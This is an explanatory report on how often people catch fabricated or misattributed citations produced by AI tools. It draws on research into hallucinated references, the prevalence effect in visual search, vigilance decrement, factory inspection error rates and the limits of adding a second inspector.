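# How often people catch fabricated or misattributed citations from AI

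## What it takes to catch a false citation

A citation lets readers check a claim against the work that should support it. AI systems now write citations in large numbers, and some are false because the work does not exist or does not support the claim. The problem became widely known in 2023, when a court sanctioned a New York attorney in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief with cases that ChatGPT had invented. It has since reached the scientific literature. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) conservatively estimates that papers from 2025 alone contain 146,932 references to works that do not exist. The usual safeguard is to tell users to verify the sources. How well this works depends on whether people check and what they find when they do.

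### The parts of a citation that can be false

Anyone who cites a work vouches that it exists, that the named people wrote it, and that it supports the claim. In an invented example, an article on hospital staffing states that nurses make a third more medication errors on night shifts than on day shifts, and cites Harrow and Lindqvist, "Shift timing and drug errors", *Journal of Ward Practice*, 2019.

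There may be no article with that title in any journal. The article may be real, but written by Okoro and Bell, while Harrow and Lindqvist wrote about something else. Or Harrow and Lindqvist may have written it, but reported no difference between the shifts.

A *fabricated citation* refers to a work that does not exist. This includes a reference assembled from parts of real works, such as Okoro and Bell's title under Harrow and Lindqvist's names. A *misattributed citation* refers to a real work that does not contain what the writer cites it for. Clerical slips, such as a wrong page number, are less serious because the reader can still find the work, and human authors made them long before chatbots.

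Readers can catch a fabricated citation with an *existence check*, which means looking the reference up in a catalogue or on the publisher's site to see whether the work exists as described. A misattributed citation passes that check because the work is real, so catching it requires a *support check*, which means reading the work to see whether it backs the claim. A support check takes far longer and often requires some knowledge of the field.

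### How a language model comes to write one

A large language model generates text by predicting likely next words from patterns in its training data, and Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, traces its plausible falsehoods to that mechanism. References follow a very regular pattern of surnames, a year, a title worded like others in the field, and a journal. The exact wording of a famous paper's reference recurs so often in the training data that the likely continuation is also the true one. For an obscure paper, the model has learned the pattern but few of the facts, so it can produce a false reference that looks just like a real one.

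A search tool helps, but the model can still garble what it finds. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave three models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash) the titles and authors of 931 real papers and asked for a full reference to each, with search switched on. The models got 83.6% of the individual fields right, but only 50.9% of the references were right in every field. Some references had a single wrong field, such as the volume number, while others had the wrong author, title and venue together, as though the model had substituted another paper. Many of the errors were clerical, so the 49% of references with errors were not all fabrications. Errors also seem to cluster within references, because if they had fallen at random across the eight or so fields scored per reference, fewer than a quarter of the references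 would have been fully correct. Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for much-cited ones, so the models still relied heavily on memory even with search.

A model can also retrieve the right page and misreport it. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on investment research, includes a report that said the UK competition authority had closed its investigation into Amazon's marketplace in February 2024. The report linked to the authority's page on the case, where the timetable lists the closure as 3 November. Another report correctly gave the price of Synopsys's takeover of Ansys as $35 billion, but cited a page that had apparently never existed. The second error is awkward for checkers because anyone who already knows the price has little reason to open the link.

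Finally, the false reference may already be on the web. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, the librarian aarontay describes a non-existent paper with 43 citations in Google Scholar, some from papers dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT. When asked to find the paper, the free version of ChatGPT answered that it existed and pointed to a journal page that only cited it. People can make the same mistake, because Google Scholar creates stub entries for some references it cannot match to any document, and a hurried reader may take a stub as proof that the paper exists.

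Developers can prevent most fabricated citations in a tool that searches a curated database. As aarontay explains, the model writes only an identifier for the passage it has used. Ordinary software then confirms that the identifier belongs to a retrieved document and replaces it with the stored reference. The model never composes a reference, so it has almost no chance to invent one, though it can still misstate what the document says.

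### How often current tools produce them

The best-known figures date from 2023, when Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews and tried to find every work cited. They found that 55% of the citations from GPT-3.5 and 18% of those from GPT-4 were fake. Both models wrote from memory. In the GhostCite benchmark, published in early 2026, rates for 13 models writing from memory still ranged from 14% to 95%. The subject also makes a large difference. Shao cites a 2025 test on scientific topics with a broad and settled consensus, in which only 0.6% of ChatGPT's academic references were false.

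Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) provide the most detailed measurement for tools that search, in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*. They tested every link in the answers that ten commercial systems, mostly from 2024 and 2025, gave to 100 research questions. They counted a link as invented if it was dead and the Wayback Machine, a public web archive, had no copy of the page. By that test, between 3.0% and 13.3% of links were invented, depending on the system.

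Deep research agents, which search in many steps and write long reports, invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for models that ran a simpler search. But the group included only two agents, and Google's supplied almost three quarters of the links. Google's agent invented 13.3% of its links and OpenAI's invented 3.5%, which is below the average for the simpler systems, so the gap probably reflects one product more than deep research in general. Google's agent also gave an average of 113 links per question, or about 15 invented links per report.

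It is safer to treat Rao and colleagues' rates as estimates that could be too high or too low. The researchers call them lower bounds, but that is doubtful because a real page that the archive never copied also counts as invented. The rates also cover only whether a link ever led anywhere, so a working link to an irrelevant page passes.

Users often cannot tell which set of rates applies to an answer, because the model determines whether to search. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, sent the same 1,000 user prompts to several models. GPT-5.3-chat searched the web on 14% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 83%. These were everyday prompts, and requests for references may well trigger searches more often.

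The newest evidence is more encouraging. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, a Stanford study from November 2026, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 well-known findings about language models on 20 newer ones. When they gave the 2023 literature-review prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, fabricated citations were rare, though some models still produced them. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, reads their results as showing fabrication rates at or near zero for the best models. The study is probably the basis for the headline "Hallucinated references may be a thing of the past", which appeared on 28 November 2026 in *Weekend reads* (2026), a weekly digest from Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn papers.

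The improvement is real and large, but the headline slightly overstates the study's findings. Queen and Zou class a finding as expired once the effect has shrunk to a fifth or less of its original size, so an effect that started at 55% could still be 11%. A finding can also count as expired while the effect remains strong in individual models. They list false statements about niche subjects among the problems that have weakened but not disappeared. Invented references are therefore probably nearly gone for the best models on widely covered subjects. But people still use older and cheaper models, and the false references already in print will stay there until someone removes them.

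Misattributed citations are likely to persist longer than invented ones. Rao and colleagues report that an earlier benchmark put the citation accuracy of deep research systems at 78% to 94%, and that benchmark assumed readers could open the cited pages. In *Deep FinResearch Bench*, 10% to 20% of claims could not be verified from their citations, a figure that includes both kinds of error. Invented links are much easier to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a tool for testing their own links, the share of dead links fell from as much as 16% to below 1% for all three. There is no comparably simple test for whether a page supports a sentence. As tools improve, a growing share of the remaining false citations will therefore be ones that can be caught only by checking the page against the claim.

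### From looking up to correcting

For a false citation to disappear from a document, someone has to look it up, recognise that it is false, and get it changed. Each step loses some. The *look-up rate* is the share of citations that a checker actually looks up. The *recognition rate* is the share of false citations that the checker recognises as false after looking them up. Some share of those then gets corrected. Multiplying the three gives the *catch rate*, the share of all false citations in the document that the whole process finds and puts right:

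catch rate = look-up rate × recognition rate × share corrected

The share of false citations that get found and fixed can't exceed the share that an editor looks up. Suppose a document contains 100 false citations and an editor looks up one citation in five, including about 20 of the false ones. If the editor recognizes 95% of those as false and the author fixes 90% of the ones recognized, about 17 get fixed (0.20 × 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 0.17). The other 83 remain, mostly because the editor never looked them up. These numbers are made up, but they show why looking up more citations can help more than recognizing false ones better. With perfect recognition, 18 would get fixed, while looking up twice as many citations with the same skill would get 34 fixed.

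The formula assumes that the editor looks up false citations as often as sound ones. An editor who is good at spotting odd references will catch more than the formula predicts, and one who mostly looks up familiar names will catch fewer. The recognition rate also depends on the kind of check. Someone who looks up every reference without reading any of the works may recognise nearly all the fabricated citations but none of the misattributed ones, so a single recognition rate for a document that contains both can mislead badly.

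A writer can doubt a citation and still fail to correct it before submission. In March 2026, Retraction Watch reported on a psychologist whose journal article contained false references. She had kept her real sources in a reference manager, but each round of redrafting, with tools that included AI, introduced invented ones. She told the site that she "either deleted or kept in to verify later" these references, and that she then submitted the wrong draft by accident. By her account, that draft included some references she already doubted.

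### Telling good from bad, and being ready to say "bad"

A checker can make two kinds of mistakes when judging a citation. Accepting a false citation as sound is a *miss*, and marking a sound citation as false is a *false alarm*. Correctly marking a false citation as false is a *hit*. The *miss rate* is the share of false citations that the checker accepts, which equals one minus the hit rate.

A high hit rate does not by itself show a good checker, since anyone can score 100% by rejecting everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists borrowed from work on radar, deals with this by separating two quantities. Imagine that each citation raises some degree of doubt in the checker's mind. False citations raise more doubt on average, but the two groups overlap: some false ones look fine and some sound ones look fishy. *Sensitivity* is the distance between the averages of the two groups,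 and it measures how well the checker can tell good from bad. The *criterion* is the amount of doubt at which the checker is ready to say "bad". Sensitivity, written d′, comes from the two observable rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Both checkers below have a d′ of about 2 and review the same 1,000 citations, 50 of which are false.

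| | Ready to say "bad" | Reluctant to say "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 84% | 50% |
| Miss rate | 16% | 50% |
| False-alarm rate | 16% | 2% |
| False citations found, of 50 | 42 | 25 |
| Sound citations flagged, of 950 | 152 | 19 |
| Flags that are right | about 1 in 5 | just over 1 in 2 |

The reluctant checker misses three times as many errors but is no worse at telling errors from correct citations. The right remedy would be a lower criterion for flagging a citation rather than training, although this would also produce more false alarms. Rao and colleagues faced the same kind of choice in the larger part of their study, where between 6.6% and 17.0% of links, depending on the model, led to sites that refused their automated request. They excluded these pages rather than counting them as dead, and an audit with a real browser found 99.7% of them live.

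*Prevalence*, the share of inspected items that are errors, was 5% in the table. If prevalence falls to 1% and the ready checker's hit and false-alarm rates stay the same, the checker finds 8 of the 10 false citations and wrongly flags about 158 sound ones, so only one flag in twenty is right. Anyone who has to follow up those flags has a reason to become more reluctant to flag citations, and a more reluctant checker misses more false ones.

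## Rare targets in baggage scans and laboratory searches

People become more reluctant to report a target when targets are rare, so they miss a larger share of them. Psychologists call this rise in the miss rate the *prevalence effect*. They have spent two decades measuring it, mostly with visual search tasks, in which a person looks for a target among other items and says whether it is present. Airport security and radiology prompted much of the research, since weapons and tumours are rare and missing one can be fatal.

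### How many rare targets people miss

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) published the best-known demonstration that people miss targets more often when targets are rare, in *Nature*. Volunteers searched arrays of objects, somewhat like the jumble a baggage screener sees, answered "present" or "absent", and then learned whether they were right. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the arrays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

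Wolfe's group repeated the experiment with more realistic material and published the full results in 2007. According to the conference abstract, *Errors in Low Prevalence Visual Search*, the researchers built virtual bags of 3 to 18 objects from real X-ray images and asked volunteers to find guns and knives. The volunteers missed 18% of the weapons when half the bags contained one, and 40% when only 1% did. The bags were harder to search than the original arrays at both prevalences, but the miss rate rose by almost the same amount when targets were rare, 22 percentage points compared with 23 in the original experiment.

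Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* (2013) summarises a study in which radiologists missed 30% of a set of cancers during normal clinical work, where cancer is rare. Six radiologists later reviewed the same cases in a session where half the cases had cancer, and they missed only 12%. A special session differs from a working day in other ways, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, the researchers suggest that rarity might account for about half of the cancers that screening misses.

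Few laboratories test prevalences below 1%, because a volunteer would have to search thousands of arrays to see a handful of targets. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, avoided this problem by using millions of searches from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players inspect luggage for forbidden items. Of the game's 78 forbidden items, 30 appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found those items only 27% of the time, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time.

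Detection rose with the logarithm of an item's frequency, so each tenfold increase in frequency brought a similar gain. The comparison is between different items, and some of the rare ones may have been harder to spot regardless of frequency. But frequency alone explained about 92% of the variation, so other causes could explain little of it unless they were correlated with frequency. Detection depended on the frequency of the particular item, so a player who found plenty of common weapons could still be very bad at finding a rare one.

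### Stopping sooner and demanding more evidence

People searching a bag inspect one item after another until they find the target or give up and answer "absent". In 2010 Wolfe and Van Wert proposed that rarity changes both how people judge each item and when they give up. Their proposal is now a leading account of the effect.

The *quitting threshold* is how long a person is willing to search before answering "absent". When targets are rare, "absent" is almost always the right answer, however quickly the person gives it. People therefore learn to stop sooner, and when a target is present, they may stop before finding it.

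When guns are rare, people also want a clearer view before they report one, because most gun-shaped objects turn out to be something else. As a result, they can look straight at a real gun and not report it.

Eye tracking can be used to distinguish these two failures. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tracked 32 students who searched arrays of 24 letter-like shapes for either of two targets, each present in 10% of the arrays. The students looked directly at an average of only 16.5 of the 24 shapes before correctly answering "absent". They missed 32% of the targets. In a little over half of those misses, they never looked at the target, and in the rest they looked at it but still answered "absent".

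The evidence that the criterion shifts is very strong. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons between low and medium prevalence from 29 publications. At low prevalence the criterion moved towards "absent" by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect for psychology. Sensitivity did not reliably change, and neither result differed detectably between professionals and novices.

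The average may be somewhat inflated. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can happen when small studies that find little effect go unpublished, though Caruso and colleagues think real differences between the experiments are the likelier cause. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. The direction of the effect is still not in serious doubt. Since sensitivity holds up, more training in what a target looks like would not address the main problem.

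Slowing people down does not address it either. In the baggage experiment, the researchers gave volunteers "speeding tickets", warnings that appeared when they answered "absent" too quickly. The volunteers then took about 0.7 seconds longer over those answers, but their miss rates stayed high. We would expect this if the criterion matters as much as the quitting threshold, since extra time does not reduce the evidence a person needs before reporting a target.

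### The dispute over correctable mistakes

In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff argued that many of these misses were mistakes in pressing the key. They suggested that after hundreds of "absent" answers in a row, people press the "absent" key before they can stop themselves, then realise a moment later that they saw a target.

To test this, they asked 20 young adults to look for a tool among toys, clothing, birds, and fruit and vegetables. Each person searched 1,400 arrays, in blocks where 50%, 10% or 2% of the arrays contained a tool. Half the participants could reverse an answer by pressing the Escape key during the next array.

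| | 50% prevalence | 10% prevalence | 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses, no correction allowed | 10% | 19% | 31% |
| False alarms, no correction allowed | 0.70% | 0.22% | 0.06% |
| Misses, correction allowed, first answers | 8% | 19% | 27% |
| Misses, correction allowed, final answers | 4% | 10% | 10% |

The people who could correct their answers initially missed about as many tools as the others, but when tools were rarest, they went on to fix more than half of those misses. Of all corrections, 94% fixed a miss. These people had clearly noticed many of the tools they first reported as absent.

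The results from the group without corrections are also an example of a criterion shift. Sensitivity (d′), calculated from the group's average rates, was about 3.7 at all three prevalences, even though the miss rate tripled. This estimate is rough because participants made only a handful of false alarms in each block.

Fleck and Mitroff went too far in concluding that prevalence does not affect the error rate when people can correct themselves. Even after corrections, people missed 4% of targets at high prevalence and 10% at low prevalence. With ten people per group and 20 rare targets per person, the experiment could easily have failed to confirm a real difference of that size. In 2009 Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe reported that people still often missed some types of rare target when they could correct their answers. The eye-tracking results also suggest that corrections can't prevent every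 miss, since a person who never looked at a target has no reason to change their answer.

So slips of the hand probably explain a good part of the effect in fast, simple tasks and much less of it elsewhere. Fleck and Mitroff point out that their participants took under three seconds per array, while a radiologist typically spends 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray and reads fewer than 100 a day. They therefore doubted that prevalence matters much in radiology, and cited a 2003 study that found no significant effect on radiologists' accuracy. The later mammography results suggest that it does matter there, presumably through the two thresholds.

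### Expectations and wandering minds

The size of the effect also depends on whether people get feedback on their answers. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shifted by almost one standard deviation more in experiments that gave feedback after every answer than in experiments that gave none. People who are told repeatedly that "absent" was correct soon learn how rare targets are. Most real inspectors get no such feedback, so laboratory studies may overstate how much inspectors miss because of rarity.

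In some experiments the effect disappears without feedback. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) had people search for a T among Ls, with the T present in either 80% or 20% of the arrays. People who received feedback missed more targets at the lower prevalence, as usual. A second group received no feedback, and its miss rate did not reliably change, but it raised more false alarms when targets were rare, perhaps because people who keep answering "absent" begin to suspect they are missing something.

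This seems to conflict with Fleck and Mitroff, who gave no feedback and still found a miss rate of 31%. But they used a much lower prevalence, and they told participants before each set of arrays how common the tools would be, so participants did not need feedback to learn that tools were rare. The common factor in these results seems to be the belief that targets are rare, whatever its source.

A newer and quite different explanation is that people miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), 60 people searched 1,420 arrays each for a T, which appeared in 10% of the arrays for some people and 50% for others. After a quarter of the arrays, a prompt asked whether they had been thinking about the search or about something else. People were less accurate when their minds had wandered,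 and mind wandering accounted for most of the prevalence effect in most of the analyses.

If this holds up, people miss rare targets largely because searching for them is boring. The idea is plausible but does not fit all of the facts. People took longer to answer "absent" when their minds had wandered, whereas low prevalence makes people answer "absent" faster. The researchers also relied on people's own reports of mind wandering and did not control whose mind wandered, so something else, such as tiredness, could have caused both the wandering and the misses.

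### Remedies and their limits

Warning people is the easiest remedy, but it does not seem to help much. Fleck and Mitroff told their participants that targets would be rare and that they should resist answering "absent" automatically. Participants who could not correct their answers still missed 31% of the rare targets. The mammography researchers argue that people have little voluntary control over this aspect of search, so reminding themselves that a rare target is important does not help.

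Becker and colleagues list several other failed attempts. Showing people which parts of the display they had not yet looked at did not make them search more thoroughly. Filming them improved detection overall but left the gap between rare and common targets as wide as before. Splitting each display in half did not shrink the gap, and making people wait before answering did not remove it.

Having two people search the same material has had mixed results. How much the second person helps depends on whether both miss the same things. *Errors in visual search*, a 2024 study, found that misses of clearly visible targets are almost random. If two people each miss 30% of such targets independently, together they miss 9%. People missed hard-to-see targets more consistently, so a second person would help less with those.

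Taylor and colleagues tested a cleverer remedy in *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*. They asked people to pick the item that looked most like the target in every array, whether or not a target was present. The prevalence effect disappeared in all three of their experiments. But with this method people also pick an item from every array without a target, so someone has to decide which of the chosen items are real targets. When Gillies and Kosovicheva (2025) added that yes-or-no decision, the effect returned.

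Misleading people about their performance also works, but it can overcorrect. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, exaggerated how many targets people had missed in a mammogram search. People became so ready to report cancer that the usual bias reversed. An employer probably couldn't keep this up for long, and a hospital that did would have to deal with the extra false alarms.

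The most practical approach is to add targets. A *seeded error* is a known error deliberately added to the material to measure or improve how well checkers catch errors. Many countries require airports to do this with a system called Threat Image Projection. For cabin baggage, the system inserts a fictional gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports it in time, the system records a hit and displays a message that the image was fictional. Otherwise, it records a miss. In the United States, screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take remedial training.

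Nobody knows how many real weapons pass through a checkpoint unnoticed, so a miss rate can't be calculated from real weapons alone. Seeding scans with fictional threats makes the calculation possible because the total is known. However, the resulting score applies only to the kinds of threat in the system's library. It may also overstate screeners' ability, because the fictional threats themselves make threats more common.

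That last point complicates measurement but helps detection. In 2007 Wolfe's group interrupted a low-prevalence search with a short burst of trials in which half the arrays contained a target and people received feedback. Afterwards people were more willing to say "present", even when targets became rare again. Becker and colleagues got a similar benefit by scattering 50 "probe trials", extra arrays with a known target and feedback, among 250 ordinary ones.

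In a further experiment, 160 students looked for a T or an O. When every probe contained the same letter, the students improved only at finding that letter. Eye tracking suggested that this was because they looked sooner at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often in the probes. They did not inspect more of the display. A last experiment indicated that the probes worked by making targets seem more common, not by giving feedback.

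The benefit was also modest. In the eye-tracking experiment, probes raised the detection rate from 68% to 76%, so the students still missed about a quarter of the targets. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan. Anyone who seeds errors to keep checkers alert should therefore use the kinds they most want to catch, and should not expect seeded errors to replace a second reader.

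### What carries over to citations

Skimming a reference list for anything that looks wrong is a kind of visual search. Like a medical scan, the list stays in view until the reader moves on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts such searches with vigilance tasks, where people watch for brief signals over long periods. The reader also decides how many entries to examine and how odd an entry must look before looking it up, so both thresholds can shift. After forty sound references, an editor may stop reading closely or attribute a strange journal title to an unfamiliar field.

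None of these experiments used reference lists, so the size of the effect there is a guess. Editors rarely learn which false references they missed, and the results on feedback suggest that this should weaken the effect. But they do learn whether their suspicions were right, and an editor who looks up ten odd-looking references and finds all ten sound has learned that such suspicions rarely are. Editors may be most likely to miss rare kinds of error. In Airport Scanner, detection of each item depended on how often that particular item appeared, so an editor who corrects wrong page numbers every day could still overlook an invented paper.

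For skimming, low sensitivity is probably a bigger problem than low prevalence. A hammer looks nothing like a bird, but a language model's invented reference looks much like a real one, so an editor who fully expected to find fakes would still miss many of them.

The rarity of fabricated references should do little to lower the recognition rate when an editor checks that each reference exists by typing its title into a catalogue. The search returns either a matching record or nothing. The editor has no clutter to look through and very little evidence to weigh, so an empty result is as plain for the five-hundredth reference as for the first.

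Partial matches are the exception. If the catalogue lists the title under different authors, the editor has to decide whether this is a clerical slip or a fabricated citation, and someone who has seen a hundred slips and no fabrications will lean towards a slip. Comparing a reference with a record resembles comparing two photographs of a stranger's face. Caruso and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Papesh, Heisick and Warner in which people showed the prevalence effect in face matching, but only when they received feedback. Support checks also require judgement, so they are open to the same bias.

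The prevalence effect therefore mainly threatens the look-up rate. Suppose an editor looks up only the references that seem odd, recognises 95% of the false ones among them, and gets 90% of those corrected. If the skim picks out 93% of the false references, the catch rate is about 80%. If it picks out 70%, the catch rate falls to about 60%. The 93% and 70% are the detection rates from the 2005 experiment at high and low prevalence, and a real skim would do worse at both. An editor who looks up every reference avoids the problem, because the choice of what to check no longer depends on suspicion or on when to stop searching. But this works only if the editor reaches the end of the list, and a long run of sound references makes it very tempting to stop early.

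## Factory inspection and long watches

People also become less attentive after a long run of items without faults. During the Second World War, British airmen patrolling the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for blips from German submarines. They were well trained and had every reason to concentrate, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

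### The clock test

In Mackworth's best-known test, published in 1948, volunteers watched a pointer move round a clock-like dial in small jumps, about one per second. They had to press a key when it made a double jump, which happened at long and irregular intervals. A session usually lasted two hours. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a book chapter on the work of tank crews, detection fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly over the remaining ninety minutes.

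Psychologists call this fall in detection the *vigilance decrement*. Later experiments suggest that detection usually stops falling after 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of the drop in the first 15. The size of the drop varies a good deal. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a history of the research, compares results from three laboratories that showed people about 30 signals an hour. Detection fell from about 85% to 75% in one laboratory, and from around 70% to just above 50% in the other two.

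Mackworth also found that a telephone call during the watch, a half-hour break, or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, much as warnings did little for people searching for rare targets.

Performance does not always decline during a long watch, and the evidence on the effect of complexity is mixed. In an air traffic experiment for the FAA, the US aviation regulator, 48 men watched a display for two hours. Those with 16 targets on the screen responded more slowly as time passed, while those with 4 or 8 did not. But other experiments with up to 36 sources of signals found little or no decline over several hours, although people missed many signals throughout.

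In 1995 Judi See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies to find out which tasks produce the largest decline in sensitivity between the first and last parts of a watch. The average loss was 0.73 standard deviations. The median was lower, at 0.55, because losses were very large in a few experiments.

The effect of pace depended on what people were judging and whether they had to compare it from memory. When people judged lights or sounds against a remembered standard, the predicted loss rose from almost nothing at five items a minute to about 1.0 at sixty. When they judged letters or digits with everything they needed in view, it rose from almost nothing to about 0.5. For lights and sounds with everything in view, and for letters or digits compared from memory, the predicted loss shrank a little as the pace increased.

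### Tired, bored or reluctant

Psychologists disagree about why detection falls. Some think watching uses up a limited supply of attention, so people get worse at telling targets from everything else. Others think people get bored and miss targets while their minds drift. People may also notice as much as before but become less ready to respond.

The last explanation has the most consistent support. Swets reviewed the evidence in 1977 and found that people's criterion became stricter over time, which often accounted for the whole decline. In 1978 Craig suggested that this happens because people start a watch expecting more targets than there are, and respond less often as they learn the true rate. Results from 30 published studies fitted this idea well. If Craig is right, much of the vigilance decrement is the prevalence effect developing over a session.

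The 1995 meta-analysis found losses of sensitivity in a wide variety of tasks, which seemed to revive the idea of exhausted attention. In 2016, Thomson and colleagues argued that such losses could be an artefact. People make almost no false alarms in an easy task, so if their criterion becomes stricter, their hit rate falls but their false-alarm rate can barely fall any further. Calculated sensitivity then drops even though their actual sensitivity hasn't changed.

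To test this, Thomson and colleagues asked people to respond to words for four-legged animals. For one group, they mixed in some animals without four legs, which led to more false alarms. When the researchers compared responses to the targets with responses to these lures, they still found the stricter criterion but no longer found a loss of sensitivity.

In 2021 McCarley and Yamani used a different method and found that people lost sensitivity, adopted a stricter criterion and had more lapses, in which they failed to respond at all. *The vigilance decrement* concludes that no single explanation will cover every case, which seems right. Mackworth's remedies don't help to choose between the explanations, because a break could restore attention or relieve boredom.

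### What factory inspectors miss

Factory inspectors usually have an easier job than radar operators because the part stays in view while they examine it, but they still miss a lot. Judi See, who led the 1995 meta-analysis, later reviewed inspection research going back to the 1950s for Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. *Visual Inspection Reliability Study* (See, 2014), a set of slides summarising that 2012 review, gives common error rates of 20% to 30%. Misses were more frequent than false alarms, and no defect was found by every inspector.

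This range is an old rule of thumb. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, by See, Drury and colleagues, credits it to a 1975 publication by Drury and Fox. The paper puts the minimum error rate at about 1 in 1,000, but only for very simple accept-or-reject decisions. At the other extreme, inspectors who use a penetrating liquid to reveal surface cracks may detect only about half of them.

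The type of defect can matter more than the type of product. In See's preliminary results for small foil tabs used in weapons, accuracy ranged from about 10% for some defects to about 90% for others. Someone with a low average miss rate may still miss nearly every defect of one kind.

A low miss rate can also be misleading. *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* reports a test of 82 inspectors of nuclear weapons parts. They rejected 85% of the defective parts, slightly above the industry average of 80%, but also 35% of the good ones. In *Studies of Visual Inspection*, inspectors of computer chips rejected only 77% of the faulty chips but just 2% of the good ones. Those rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.8 for the chip inspectors and 1.4 for the weapons inspectors. The weapons inspectors missed fewer defects because they were much more willing to reject parts,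 even though they were worse at telling good parts from bad.

Inspection works less well when defects are rare, in factories as elsewhere. Drury points out that some modern production lines have defect rates of one in a million, too low for human inspection to be effective. Manufacturers then monitor the process for drift instead of looking for defects.

Giving inspectors more time has limited benefit, because it reduces misses but too much of it leads to false alarms. The chip inspectors' speeds differed sixfold, while their accuracy differed less than twofold. Good inspectors are also hard to identify in advance. Ann Speed's group at Sandia collected data from more than 1,000 airport screeners, and no test or group of tests explained more than 4% of the variation in their accuracy.

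See and colleagues complain that engineers often assume, when they design inspection procedures, that inspectors will catch everything. Telling people to verify an AI's sources relies on much the same assumption.

### What a second inspector adds

Statistical Engineering's *Repeated Inspections* describes a widespread misconception about how much adding inspectors reduces misses. In this kind of reasoning, if each inspector independently misses 30% of defects, two together would miss only 9% (0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09), and three would miss 2.7%.

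Multiplying two inspectors' miss rates underestimates how many defects get past both when some defects are harder to find than others. Suppose 75 of 100 defects are obvious and 25 are obscure, and each inspector misses 10% of the obvious ones and 90% of the obscure ones. Each inspector then misses 30 defects, so multiplying the overall rates (30% × 30%) predicts that 9 will get past both. The actual number is about 21, made up of fewer than one obvious defect (75 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.75) and about 20 obscure ones (25 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 20.25). Adding a third inspector would still leave about 18.

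The general formula, for inspectors with the same strengths and weaknesses, is

share missed by both = (average miss rate)² + variance of the miss rate across defects

In the example this is 0.09 + 0.12 = 0.21. Even if the inspectors don't influence each other, their misses coincide because the same defects are hard for both of them.

Hulleman, Sergi and Wolfe (2026), in *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, measured how often people miss the same thing twice. They had 22 people search for Ts among Ls and showed them each display twice. When a display contained two clearly visible Ts, people missed a T both times in 4.8% of cases, about as often as chance predicts. When one of the Ts was faint, this rose to 17.8%. The excess came from people missing the same T both times, which happened in 12.8% of these displays, compared with the 6.8% predicted by chance.

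This experiment tested the same people twice, so it cannot directly measure how often two different people miss the same target. But a letter that is faint for one person is likely to be faint for another. The chip inspectors also repeated their own judgements very consistently, which suggests that a second look by the same person adds little. See's review found that detection was not stable over time, so some luck must be involved too.

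When targets are all about equally hard, a prediction that assumes two people miss them independently can be nearly right. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, asked people to look for a letter E in simulated mammograms, 10% of which contained one. People working alone found 39.8% of the targets, while pairs whose members could not see each other's marks found 70.9%. The prediction from the solo rate is 63.7%, but members of pairs happened to do slightly better individually, finding about 50% and 46%. The prediction from those rates is 73%. Pairs also raised more false alarms, an average of 3.0 compared with 1.6 for people working alone.

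*The Two-Inspector Problem* (1986), a modelling study, found that the method of combining two inspectors' verdicts changed performance by only 5% to 10%.

See tried a less expensive form of second inspection with the weapons parts, giving the second inspector only those that the first had judged with low or medium confidence. Early results looked promising, but it was not an effective way to improve accuracy. Presumably inspectors were confident about many of the parts they got wrong.

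### Less care when someone else also checks

A second inspector may also try less hard because of *social loafing*, the tendency to put less effort into a task when working in a team than when doing it alone. Conte and Jacobs (1997), in *Redundant systems influences on performance*, looked for this in a routine error-checking task unusually similar to checking references. Cymek recounts that people who checked a document after a highly reliable colleague spent less time on it and missed more errors, but those who followed a less reliable colleague did not.

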